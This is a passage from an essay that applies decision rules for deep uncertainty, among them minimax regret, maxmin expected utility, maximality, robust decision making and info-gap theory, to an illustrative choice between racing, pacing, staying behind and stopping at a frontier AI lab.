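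The reply works well for a doctor with a fixed list of treatments, but an AI lab's list of options is open-ended, and people disagree about what belongs on it. If dissolving the lab is possible, leaving that option out would be a mistake, but including it makes the choice depend on a guess about a campaign that the lab will not fund.

### What the axioms settle

Mathematicians have tried to choose between such rules by working out which principles each one satisfies. Milnor began this work in *Games Against Nature* (1951). Puppe and Schlag revise his results in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006), starting from principles that both maximin and minimax regret satisfy. For example, an option that is better in every state must rank higher, and renaming the states or listing one of them twice must not change the ranking.

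Two further principles separate the rules:

- Maximin is the only rule that satisfies the shared principles, keeps its ranking whatever new option someone adds, and is unaffected when every option is mixed with the same sure outcome.
- Minimax regret is the only rule that satisfies the shared principles, keeps its ranking when the new option is never the sole best in any state, and is unaffected when every option is mixed with the same outside risk, even one that varies between states.

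Closing quietly, with its earlier scores of 90, 40, 62 and 8, is not the best option in any state, so adding it cannot change the regret ranking. Dissolving can, because it is the best option in the hard state. Under the axioms, the lab therefore has to choose between two kinds of stability. Under maximin, rejected options cannot change what the lab should do, but a safeguard invented by someone else can. Under minimax regret, the reverse is true.

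The proofs also require the possible outcomes in different states to overlap. The outcomes in the lab's original table do not overlap, because the best in the hard state is 20 and the worst in the steerable state is 40. If no other outcomes were possible, the axioms would also permit a rule that ignored the hard state. The axioms alone cannot show how seriously a lab should take that state.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, unifies several versions of the theory and uses violations of Chernoff's principle to identify when a chooser perceives ambiguity. In a related result, Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any rule that combines regrets continuously and obeys the principle is equivalent to maximising expected value under some assignment of probabilities to the states. A lab that wants to use regret without letting rejected options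 affect its choice must therefore assign probabilities to the states, which it was trying to avoid.

### "Least worst regret" in electricity planning

Planners of British electricity infrastructure use the rule, which they call "least worst regret". It suits public bodies because they can follow a clear procedure without defending probabilities, which makes it harder for companies to accuse them of favouritism.

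In 2015, National Grid had to recommend how much generating capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20. Too little would risk power cuts, and too much would waste money. The company considered 19 scenarios and arrived at 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary show that the two most extreme scenarios alone produce the same answer. The other 17 could change without affecting it, as long as they did not become more extreme than those two. In 2021, a government-appointed panel of technical experts was still concerned about how extreme the deciding scenarios were.

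The planners avoided arguing about probabilities, but the choice of extreme scenarios came to matter almost as much. The lab has the same problem. Removing the easy state from its table would not change any option's largest regret, so the answer depends on which versions of the other three states the author considers plausible.

Anderson and Zachary also warn that companies submitting projects for approval could manipulate the rule. If costs can take any value, a company whose project is the single best option in one scenario can make the rule select that project by adding a suitably designed alternative. Someone drafting a table for a lab's board could do the same by adding a bold option that the board was sure to reject.

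As a remedy, they suggest measuring each option against the median result in each state instead of the best, so that extreme entries matter less. With the original four options, the paced frontier still ranks first. When dissolving is added, staying behind wins again, by only 2 points, but the result is now the same for any hard-state entry for dissolving from 12 percent up. Using the median therefore prevents people from manipulating the choice by exaggerating how well a campaign would do, but they can still manipulate it by adding the campaign to the list.

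### What the lab could do and what the world could do

Many critics of frontier labs have a different comparison in mind. They measure a lab against an enforced international halt, which might give chances of 90, 85, 90 and 80 percent. No lab can choose this, but it could still serve as a yardstick:

| Option | Easy | Steerable | Racing | Hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pace | 0 | 5 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
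| Paced frontier | 2 | 10 | 35 | 70 | 70 |
| Behind the frontier | 4 | 35 | 30 | 68 | 68 |
| Stop and campaign | 8 | 45 | 25 | 60 | 60 |

Stopping now ranks first by regret, and the whole order is the same as under maximin, because a halt would work fairly well in every state. Manski points out that the two rules coincide when the best attainable result is equal in all states, and here it varies only from 80 to 98.

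Each figure in the table combines two shortfalls. In the hard state, full pace scores 15 points below the lab's best option, which scores 60 points below a halt. The lab is responsible for the 15 points, but none of its own options would remove the 60. Although the 60 points are the same for all four options, they decide the ranking because they make the figures in the hard column larger than those in the other columns.

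Most of the theory favours judging the lab's choice against the other options open to it. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that advice should "respect actuality" by referring only to the choice a person actually faces. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, similarly calculate a player's regret by holding the other players' strategies fixed and asking what that player could have done differently. This method excludes a halt as a comparison, because a halt requires the other players to change too.

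The entry for stopping in the hard state already includes the chance that a campaign brings about a halt. If the lab could achieve more than that, the right correction is to raise the entry, not to compare the lab with governments.

Governments acting together could choose a halt, so their options should include it. Its largest regret would be only 8 points, in the easy state, not counting any benefits of AI that it would prevent or delay. The same rule can therefore recommend a halt to governments and pacing to a lab that has to act alone, and neither result is evidence for what the other should do.

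Options that a lab once had and gave up are a harder case. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, distinguish the options a person can still choose from those used to calculate regret, and ask whether the second list should include lost opportunities. Suppose a lab can pause now, race for a year and then pause, or race throughout. The chances of avoiding catastrophe are again illustrative:

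| Plan | If the danger is high | If the danger is low |
|---|---|---|
| Pause now | 70 | 60 |
| Race for a year, then pause | 60 | 78 |
| Race throughout | 50 | 90 |

The largest regret is 30 for pausing at the start, 12 for racing for a year and then pausing, and 20 for racing on without a pause, so the lab chooses the second plan. After a year, it can no longer pause at the start. If it compares only the two remaining plans, the largest regret is 12 for pausing and 10 for racing on, so it races on, although it has learned nothing new. If it keeps the lost option in the comparison, the largest regret for racing on is 20, so it pauses as planned.

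Halpern and Leung prove that counting lost options when calculating regret always prevents such reversals if no new information arrives. If new information does arrive, the chooser's beliefs must meet further conditions to guarantee this. A lab that promises to race now and pause later therefore has a reason to keep counting the options it has given up, because otherwise its rivals could predict that it would not pause.

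## Using ranges of probability

Maximin and minimax regret ignore how likely the four states are. A judge usually knows something about this, even when the evidence doesn't support a single probability for each state. The judge can use this partial knowledge by considering a *set of probabilities*, which contains every assignment of probabilities to the states that the evidence does not rule out. The judge then calculates each option's expected value under every assignment in the set.

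### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes situations in which many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms. In the simplest one, a person can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from an urn with 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Most people prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on.

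The better-known example has one urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet pays $100 if it wins:

| Bet | Wins on | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | $33 |
| B | Black | $0 to $67 |
| C | Red or yellow | $33 to $100 |
| D | Black or yellow | $67 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. No single probability of black fits both preferences, because the first implies that it is less than one in three and the second that it is more. The preferences also violate the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same on yellow, as do C and D, so yellow should not affect either choice. Without yellow, A is the same bet as C, and B is the same as D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Savage himself had the same preferences as most people when Ellsberg tested him.

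Economists call this kind of uncertainty about the odds *ambiguity*, and a preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*. Ellsberg described ambiguity-averse people as acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, though they do not expect the worst. A minority of people prefer the ambiguous bets, and he thought these people no less reasonable.

### Three assignments for the lab's table

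Suppose the evidence about AI leaves three assignments open. All the numbers are illustrative.

| State | Hopeful | Even | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Steerable | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Racing | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Hard | 10% | 25% | 40% |

Under the hopeful assignment, the paced frontier's expected value is 0.3 × 96 + 0.5 × 75 + 0.1 × 55 + 0.1 × 10, or 72.8. This is its overall percentage chance of avoiding catastrophe. The same calculation for every option gives:

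| Option | Hopeful | Even | Gloomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pace | 73.9 | 55.75 | 35.8 |
| Paced frontier | 72.8 | 59 | 43.1 |
| Behind the frontier | 60.4 | 54 | 43.2 |
| Stop and campaign | 55.5 | 53.75 | 47 |

Each probability assignment has a different winner. Full pace beats the paced frontier by only 1.1 points under the hopeful assignment and loses to it by 7.3 under the gloomy one. If just 6 percentage points of probability in the hopeful assignment were moved from the steerable state to the racing state, full pace would not win under any assignment.

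### The lowest expected value

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), gives axioms for a rule that fits the majority's choices in Ellsberg's experiment. The chooser finds each option's lowest expected value across the set of probabilities, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. In the urn example, the lowest values are $33 for bet A, $0 for B, $33 for C and $67 for D, so the rule favours A over B and D over C. In the lab's table, the lowest values are 35.8, 43.1, 43.2 and 47, so the rule picks stopping.

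Gilboa and Schmeidler use sets of probability assignments that include every mixture of their members. Adding the mixtures to the three assignments here does not change any option's lowest expected value, which always occurs at one of those three.

Maxmin expected utility lies between two rules that the lab has already tried. It would be the same as maximising expected value if the set contained only one probability assignment, and the same as maximin if the set contained every possible assignment, including certainty of the hard state. Evidence can therefore change the answer by shrinking the set. If the lab could rule out the gloomy assignment, the options' lowest expected values would be 55.75, 59, 54 and 53.75, and pacing would rank first with 59.

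The rule is still very cautious. In *Maximal cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2019) objects that it requires people to act as if the worst estimate for each option were correct. He thinks rationality may permit such pessimism but surely does not require it.

### Options that some assignment supports

A more permissive rule is *E-admissibility*, associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, which permits any option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability assignment in the set. Full pace, pacing and stopping all meet this condition. Staying behind the frontier does not, because under every assignment some other option has a higher expected value.

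*Maximality* is even more permissive. A chooser rejects an option only if the same rival beats it under every assignment. Staying behind is no longer rejected. Pacing beats it under the hopeful and even assignments, but staying behind beats pacing by 0.1 points under the gloomy one. It also beats full pace under the gloomy assignment, and stopping under the other two.

Maximality can permit an option that is never the best, which seems odd, but E-admissibility also has an odd feature, which Mogensen describes in general terms. Under E-admissibility, the lab may stay behind if the only alternative is any one of the other options, but not if it can stop and can also choose either full pace or pacing. Mogensen also argues that E-admissibility cannot accommodate the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, because no single probability assignment favours both, whereas maximality permits them. He does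 not claim that maximality is correct, only that it is too plausible to rule out.

The 0.1-point margin is a good reason to distrust this result. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible assignments, so a verdict that depends on the most extreme ones may be arbitrary. If the gloomy assignment gave the steerable state 11 percent and the hard state 39 percent, pacing would beat staying behind under all three assignments, and both rules would reject staying behind. Nobody has evidence about AI precise enough to settle a difference of one percentage point.

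### Ambiguity aversion as a matter of degree

Two judges who use maxmin expected utility may disagree because one has a wider set of probabilities. The set might be wider because that judge has less evidence or because that judge is more cautious, and the rule offers no way to tell which. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate the two. The judge gives each assignment a weight, μ, for how likely it is to be the right one. If *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃ are an option's expected values under the three assignments, its score is

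μ₁φ(E₁) + μ₂φ(E₂) + μ₃φ(E₃)

The weights describe the judge's beliefs, and the function φ describes the judge's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the judge is neutral and simply averages the expected values. If φ flattens as it rises, a bad expected value counts for more than an equally large good one. A convenient choice is

φ(x) = −e^(−αx) / α

where a larger α means more aversion to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues show that maxmin expected utility is the limit as this aversion becomes infinite.

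Suppose the judge gives the three assignments equal weight. The next table converts each score into the known chance of avoiding catastrophe that the judge would consider equally good:

| Aversion (α) | Full pace | Paced frontier | Behind the frontier | Stop and campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| 0.05 | 49.4 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 51.7 |
| 0.2 | 41.2 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 50.7 |
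| Infinite | 35.8 | 43.1 | 43.2 | 47 |

Pacing is the better choice until α reaches about 0.11, and stopping is better above that. At that level of ambiguity aversion, a judge would exchange an option whose chance of avoiding catastrophe is equally likely to be 40 or 60 percent for one with a known chance of about 45 percent. The first option's average chance is 50 percent, so the judge would give up about 5 percentage points to remove the ambiguity. People might be divided on whether to make that trade.

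To get this precision, the judge has to supply weights for the assignments, which may be as hard to justify as probabilities for the states. These weights can change which strategy is better. Even for a neutral judge who rules out the gloomy assignment, full pace beats pacing only if the hopeful one gets more than about 75 percent of the weight.

### Whether ambiguity also counts against stopping

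In the last table, greater aversion to ambiguity favours stopping because stopping has the narrowest range of expected values, from 47 to 55.5. The range for full pace is 35.8 to 73.9.

But stopping has a narrow range partly because the table treats its entries as exact. The 20 percent entry for stopping in the hard state assumes a one in five chance that the campaign for a halt succeeds. If the evidence were consistent with a chance as low as 5 percent, stopping's lowest expected value would fall from 47 to 42.5, below the lowest values for pacing and staying behind.

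The same thing happens if stopping could create new dangers. In the earlier state where the government seizes a closed lab's models, the chances of avoiding catastrophe are 50 percent for full pace, 45 for pacing, 30 for staying behind and 3 for stopping. If a fourth assignment gives this state a 10 percent probability and divides the other 90 percent in the same proportions as the gloomy assignment, the lowest expected values are 35.8 for full pace, 43.1 for pacing, 41.9 for staying behind and 42.6 for stopping. The most ambiguity-averse rule now recommends pacing.

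Doubts about building can reverse this again. If a paced lab might keep much less influence than assumed in the table, pacing's lowest value also falls. Ambiguity aversion will confirm a judge's opinion if they allow for ambiguity only in the options they already dislike.

The principle of Caution, from *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010), does not make stopping the default when the odds are unknown. Under this principle, someone comparing an uncertain option with a certain one should take the certain one unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every assignment of probabilities. For the lab, a certain option would have the same chance of avoiding catastrophe in every state. Stopping does not qualify, because the lab cannot be certain what its rivals will do next, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe ranges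 from 20 to 90 percent.

### When several options are permissible

Gilboa and colleagues also distinguish two standards of rational choice. A choice is objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the chooser that it is wrong. In their model, a preference is objectively rational only if the preferred option does at least as well under every assignment of probabilities being considered.

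In the lab's table, no option does at least as well as all the others under all three probability assignments. A lab that paces and a critic who thinks it should stop can therefore both hold coherent positions, but neither can prove that reason requires everyone to share theirs. Other people bear the risk of building, but this does not settle the matter in favour of stopping, because they also bear the risk that stopping would be a mistake.

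The two sides can still argue about which assignments belong in the set. If evidence ruled out the hopeful assignment, the lab could no longer defend full pace, because pacing would beat it under both of the others. If evidence ruled out the gloomy one, pacing would beat both stopping and staying behind. The most useful evidence is therefore about whether rivals would follow or race and how hard the safety problem is.

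Pacing and stopping can both be permissible without being equally good. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would settle the choice. But if stopping became 1 point better in every state, it would still be worse than pacing under the hopeful and even assignments. It would need to improve by more than 17 points to be better under all three.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, called *cluelessness*, which arises because people cannot foresee most of the consequences of their actions. Greaves's *Cluelessness* distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. In the simple form, the unknown effects cancel out in expectation, so people can act on the effects they do foresee. For example, helping someone across a road may delay other people by a few seconds, change which children they conceive and so alter the rest of history, but there is no more reason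 to expect a future dictator from helping than from not helping.

In the complex form, there are reasons to expect one act to have much better long-term effects than another, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is charity. Giving out bed nets prevents children from dying of malaria, but it also affects population size, and there are serious arguments on both sides about whether this is good. The choice between staying at the frontier and leaving has the same structure, because influence and acceleration are different kinds of effect and the evidence for them is not symmetrical.

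Mogensen uses maximality to argue for a more radical conclusion, that a donor who cares only about doing the most good may be free to choose a charity that seems clearly worse. He compares a charity that saves a child's life for about $4,500 with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. Saving lives might slightly raise or slightly lower the risk of human extinction, nobody knows which, and that effect could outweigh everything else. If at least one reasonable assignment of probabilities favours granting wishes, the donor may choose either charity.

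Mogensen expects the same problem for projects that aim directly at humanity's long-term survival, such as spreading awareness of the dangers of AI, because there is so little evidence that they work. This would apply to a safety-focused lab and to a campaign against it. He is still inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he cannot find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen’s Maximal Cluelessness*, thinks that even Mogensen understates it.

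The lab has an advantage over the donor because the effect on extinction is the whole purpose of the build-to-steer strategy, whereas for bed nets it is an unintended and probably tiny side effect. People can look for evidence about this effect, for example by asking rival companies why they adopted their safety policies. But the donor knows that the nets will save children, and the lab has no comparably certain benefit on the table's scale.

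It is also unclear what a clueless person should do. Greaves notes that if all the surviving options are permissible, the person seems free to pick arbitrarily, but she doubts that this explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. She also considers a stricter rule, by which an option is permissible only if no other option beats it under any probability assignment. The lab would then have no permissible option. She thinks the most promising view is that there is no determinate answer about whether each option is permissible. But she points out that decisions about going to war or having children have the same structure, and most people make them without being paralysed. A lab cannot avoid choosing, because carrying on as before is one of its options.

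### Replies from defenders of single probabilities

The orthodox reply, which Greaves takes seriously, is that a rational person settles on one assignment of probabilities and maximises expected value. If the lab settled on the even assignment, it would pace, and that would settle the decision. But its critics could choose a different assignment and be just as consistent.

Mogensen recounts a more forceful argument by the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose a person's probability for some event ranges from 10 to 80 percent, and somebody offers them two bets in quick succession. The first pays $15 if the event does not happen and loses $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it does not. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But each bet has a negative expected value for some probabilities in the range, so maximality permits the person to refuse both. Someone with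 a single probability would always accept at least one, since the first is worth taking below 60 percent and the second above 40 percent.

A donor could make this mistake by refusing to fund safety work inside labs because rivals might race, and then refusing to fund a campaign for a halt because rivals might have followed a careful lab. Funding both might have helped in either case. The betting example supports assessing related decisions together more strongly than it supports inventing a single probability, because a person who sees both bets coming can take them as a package worth $5 whatever the probability.

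Similar disputes have appeared in recent online discussions of AI. *A note against the maximality rule* considers someone who thinks that the probability that an AI pause would lower existential risk is between 45 and 65 percent. If a pause would do as much good when it helped as harm when it backfired, maximality would permit either supporting or opposing it. *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* argues that forecasters should combine such ranges into one number, giving the ends equal weight if they know nothing more. The midpoint here is 55 percent, which favours a pause. If the lower end were 30 percent, the midpoint would be 47.5 percent and the advice would reverse. The advice therefore depends on the ends of the range, which are usually vague.

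But a range of possible chances does not always justify a range of probabilities. Mogensen gives an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which someone draws a coin at random from an urn. The coins are biased by unknown amounts, but for every coin biased toward heads, another is equally biased toward tails. The drawn coin's chance of landing heads could be almost anything, yet the right probability to assign to heads is exactly one half. Defenders of single probabilities are right about cases with this kind of symmetry, but nobody has found a comparable symmetry between worlds where rivals copy a careful lab and worlds where they race it.

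### States that nobody has listed

Even a wide set of probabilities covers only the states in the table, and people may not have thought of everything that matters to a decision. Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues against the need for a single probability in *Should you go with your best guess?*, has also written a series of essays on this problem, called *unawareness*. Carpenter and colleagues raised a similar worry about disasters that nobody has imagined.

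A judge can allow for states missing from the list by adding one called "something else", but its entries are unknown. Suppose the judge is otherwise sure of the even assignment, under which pacing beats full pace by 3.25 points. In the added state, either option might be up to 100 points better than the other. If that state has a probability of just over 3 percent, the judge can no longer say that pacing is better, and both options become permissible.

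This makes it very easy to conclude that anything is permissible, but it rests on the extreme assumption that an unforeseen development would make catastrophe certain under one option and impossible under the other. If the judge assumes instead that the options would differ by at most 20 percentage points in the unlisted state, that state's probability has to reach about 14 percent before the ranking fails. Someone has to defend the 20-point limit, as with the estimates of Anthropic's influence, but critics can at least dispute it directly.

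## Testing for robustness

People who cannot defend a probability, or even limits on one, can often still say what result they would accept. In robust satisficing, they use that standard to choose the option that stays acceptable across the widest range of futures. Analysts measure that range in two main ways. In Robust Decision Making (RDM), they test each option in many futures, and in info-gap theory they work out how wrong a best guess can be before an option becomes unacceptable.

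### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed RDM around the year 2000. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, explain, it amounts to running the usual analysis "backward". Analysts normally predict the future and then recommend the best plan for it. In RDM they begin with a plan and look for futures in which it would fail:

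1. The people making the decision list their goals, their options and the things they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to calculate how each option would do in hundreds or thousands of futures, each based on different assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate an option's successes from its failures.
4. Everyone compares the options, looks for changes that would prevent the failures, and returns to the first step with a revised list.

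In 2007 RAND tested the long-term plan of a Californian water agency in 200 possible futures. The agency counted the plan as a failure if it cost at least 20 percent more than the best estimate, which happened in about 120 of those futures. High costs depended on three conditions occurring together: much less rain, less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. Reviewing the same plan every five years and adjusting it cut the failures to about 30, and some extra early investment cut them to 25.

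Another RAND study is closer to the lab's problem because it involved predicting other people's decisions. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied the payment from nothing to the whole loss and found that the guarantee saved money under almost any other assumption. The build-to-steer argument depends on a similar assumption about what rival developers would do if a careful lab left.

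### Counting the lab's acceptable futures

The lab's decision table can serve as a very small set of futures, one for each state. The next table shows the number of states in which each option reaches a given chance of avoiding catastrophe. These results are illustrative, as are the table entries they are based on.

| Lowest acceptable chance | Full pace | Paced frontier | Behind the frontier | Stop and campaign |
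|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Some of these results are very close. Staying behind scores exactly 50 in the steerable state, so it would fail there if its entry were one point lower. Using more futures reduces this problem. Suppose an analyst makes five versions of each state by changing all four options' scores by −10, −5, 0, 5 or 10 points, keeping every score between 0 and 100. That gives 20 futures:

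| Lowest acceptable chance | Full pace | Paced frontier | Behind the frontier | Stop and campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 50% | 11 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| 70% | 10 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

The ties for first place have gone, and each threshold has a different winner.

At a threshold of 50, every option fails in all five versions of the hard state. Pacing fails in only one other case, the worst version of the racing state. Full pace fails in four versions of the racing state, and stopping fails in four versions of the steerable state. The obvious way to improve pacing is therefore to improve its outcomes in the hard state.

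A paced lab could, for example, spend much of its money and political influence on preparing governments for a halt. Suppose this slightly weakens its position in the industry but makes its campaign as effective as one run by a lab that has closed, giving scores of 95, 70, 55 and 20. The new option passes in 18 of the 20 futures at a threshold of 20 and in 14 at a threshold of 50, matching the best of the original four options at both thresholds. At 70 it passes in eight, two fewer than full pace.

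The improvement depends on the 20 in the hard state. Dickens would probably dispute that figure, because a company that warns of catastrophe while selling its models sends a weaker signal than one that closes. If the campaign achieved nothing and the entry stayed at 10, ordinary pacing would dominate the new option.

### How wrong a best guess can be

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for decisions made with very little information. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* describes the central question as how wrong someone's data and models can be before an action no longer gives an adequate result. The most robust option is the one that tolerates the largest error.

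For the lab, suppose the best guess is the hopeful assignment of probabilities to the states, and the worry is that the gloomy one is nearer the truth. Let *h* be the share of weight that moves from the first to the second. An option's expected value is then

(1 − *h*) × hopeful value + *h* × gloomy value

If *A* is the lowest acceptable value, the largest tolerable share is

*h* = (hopeful value − *A*) / (hopeful value − gloomy value)

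The paced frontier's expected value is 72.8 under the hopeful assignment and 43.1 under the gloomy one. If the lab will accept 50, the tolerable share is 22.8 / 29.7, or about 0.77. The same calculation for each option gives:

| Lowest acceptable value | Full pace | Paced frontier | Behind the frontier | Stop and campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
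| 60 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.02 | Unacceptable |
| 73 | 0.02 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

When the chooser requires a value of at least 48, stopping is the most robust option because the gloomy assignment hardly reduces its value. Pacing becomes the most robust at a requirement of about 48.6, and full pace at about 68.9. At 73, only full pace meets the requirement, and it can tolerate almost no error. Every option tolerates less error as the chooser demands more, and *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2001) treats such trade-offs as central to info-gap theory.

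The theory also measures how far a guess has to be wrong before an unusually good result becomes possible. Suppose the best guess is the even assignment, the lab hopes for an expected value of 65, and weight moves towards the hopeful assignment. Pacing reaches 65 once 43 percent of the weight has moved and full pace reaches it at 51 percent, but staying behind and stopping never do.

The answer depends heavily on the best guess. If the lab starts from the even assignment and worries about the gloomy one, full pace is never the most robust option, whatever value the lab will accept. If it starts from the gloomy assignment, every option is already below 50, so none is acceptable. That dependence is awkward in a method for people who distrust their best guess. The theory has fierce critics. *Review 2-2022* (2022), which examines a chapter by Ben-Haim, appears under the heading "The rise and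 rise of voodoo decision making".

The ranking also depends on the direction of the error. The calculation above considers only errors towards the gloomy assignment. An info-gap analysis usually allows for the most harmful error of a given size, which here would move all the weight to the hard state. With an acceptable value of 48, the tolerable shares then fall to 0.39 for pacing, 0.38 for full pace, 0.26 for staying behind and 0.21 for stopping. Stopping drops from first place to last because its value under the hopeful assignment is 55.5, only 7.5 above the acceptable value.

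### What counts as acceptable

In both methods, the choice of threshold largely determines which option wins. Raising it from 48 to 50 percent switches the info-gap result from stopping to pacing. Evidence about AI cannot settle which threshold is right, because the threshold expresses how much danger someone is willing to accept on behalf of everyone else. The water agency could set its own limit on extra costs because its customers would pay them, but a lab that sets its own threshold for catastrophe is making an ethical decision for people it has not consulted.

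The thresholds used here are also very low by ordinary standards. Requiring only a 70 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe means accepting a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. But a judge can't simply insist on a much safer figure. At 99 percent, no option passes even in the easy state, so robust satisficing can't be used to choose among them.

Surprisingly, a judge who will tolerate an 80 percent chance of catastrophe should favour stopping, while one who will tolerate only 30 percent should favour full pace. No option gives a 70 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in the hard state, so that state doesn't affect the stricter judge's choice. That choice depends only on the states where 70 percent is possible, and those are mostly the ones where a fast lab does well. Counting passes and failures also hides how bad a failure is. In the hard state, full pace leaves a 5 percent chance of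 avoiding catastrophe and stopping leaves a 20 percent chance, but both count as failures at a threshold of 70 percent.

Reporting results for only one threshold and calling the winner robust is therefore misleading. Analysts should show results for a range of thresholds and justify the one that determines their conclusion.

### Whether counting futures brings back probabilities

Picking the option that gives an acceptable outcome in the most futures is equivalent to assuming that every future is equally likely and maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) regard this as a serious challenge to a method designed for people who reject such probabilities. The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta had already noted in 1972 that their own robustness rule was equivalent to using equal probabilities, with an acceptable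 outcome worth 1 and any other worth 0.

In the lab's four-state table, at least one leading option at each of the three thresholds passes in every state where any other option does, so changing the equal weights could not put another option ahead of it. At a threshold of 62, however, three options tie with two passes each. Full pace and pacing pass in the easy and steerable states, and stopping passes in the easy and racing states. Splitting the racing state into one for commercial rivals and one for foreign governments would give stopping three passes and the lead. Splitting the steerable state instead would put stopping behind the other two.

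Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply for analysts who count probability assignments instead of states. These analysts count how many of the assignments consistent with the evidence give an option an acceptable expected value. This count would be a probability if exactly one assignment were correct and nobody knew which. But some philosophers, including James Joyce, think that vague evidence calls for vague opinions. On their view, the whole set of assignments represents the right state of mind and its members are not candidates for the one correct assignment, so the size of a group of assignments is not the probability that one of them is correct.

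The distinction matters because probabilities about probabilities reduce to ordinary probabilities, as Savage pointed out. If the hopeful, even and gloomy assignments each had a one-in-three chance of being correct, the hard state would have a probability of 25 percent and the steerable state about 28 percent. The lab could then maximise expected value and would not need a robustness test.

Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure that their reply will persuade people. RDM researchers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails for the more common practice of counting futures, since exactly one future will happen.

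The challenge is less damaging if analysts use RDM to find weaknesses rather than to rank options. Lempert and three colleagues wrote in 2006 that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs. Whatever weights they use, analysts will find that pacing fails mainly in the hard state, while stopping also fails in the steerable one. But a lab still has to choose a strategy, which requires some view of how much each failure matters.

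### Why settle for "good enough"

Wanting a robust choice doesn't by itself justify accepting less than the best. Martin Starr's *domain criterion*, which RDM's developers cite as an inspiration, selects the option that is best under the largest number of probability assignments. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why anyone should instead prefer an option that is merely satisfactory under many of them.

Their answer comes from voting theory. Starr's rule resembles an election in which each assignment counts as one vote for the option that does best under it. Suppose 60 percent of voters want a climate policy that combines taxes with subsidies, and 40 percent want taxes alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly between them, and taxes alone will win with 40 percent against 30 percent for each version. Under approval voting, people can vote for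 every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of either version would vote for both.

The lab's table has the same weakness if each state counts as one vote for its best option. Full pace gets two votes, stopping gets two and pacing gets none. If we add another version of full pace that shares slightly more safety research and scores 97, 81, 40 and 5, it becomes the best option in the steerable state. Full pace and the new version then get one vote each and stopping wins with two, although nobody has learned anything new about stopping. With approval voting at a threshold of 50, the new version gets two votes, and pacing and staying behind still lead with three each.

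This protection requires a fixed threshold. RDM studies more often call an outcome satisfactory if its regret is small, so adding an option can change which outcomes are satisfactory. For example, if a small regret means 10 points or less, pacing passes in all four states. If the lab could also dissolve itself and fund a campaign, pacing would pass in only three, the same number as dissolving. With a fixed threshold of 50, pacing passes in three states and dissolving in two, with or without the new option.

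Mogensen and Thorstad also think regret is the wrong measure where a catastrophe is possible. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if they learned that nothing could have prevented it. In the hard state, stopping has no regret but still leaves an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a danger that a fixed threshold captures.

Lempert and two colleagues defended regret in 2003 as a measure that helps decision-makers avoid choices that would look foolish in hindsight. Regret is useful for comparing a lab's options, but not for deciding whether the result is safe enough. A lab could measure both regret and safety, and state which measure supports which conclusion.

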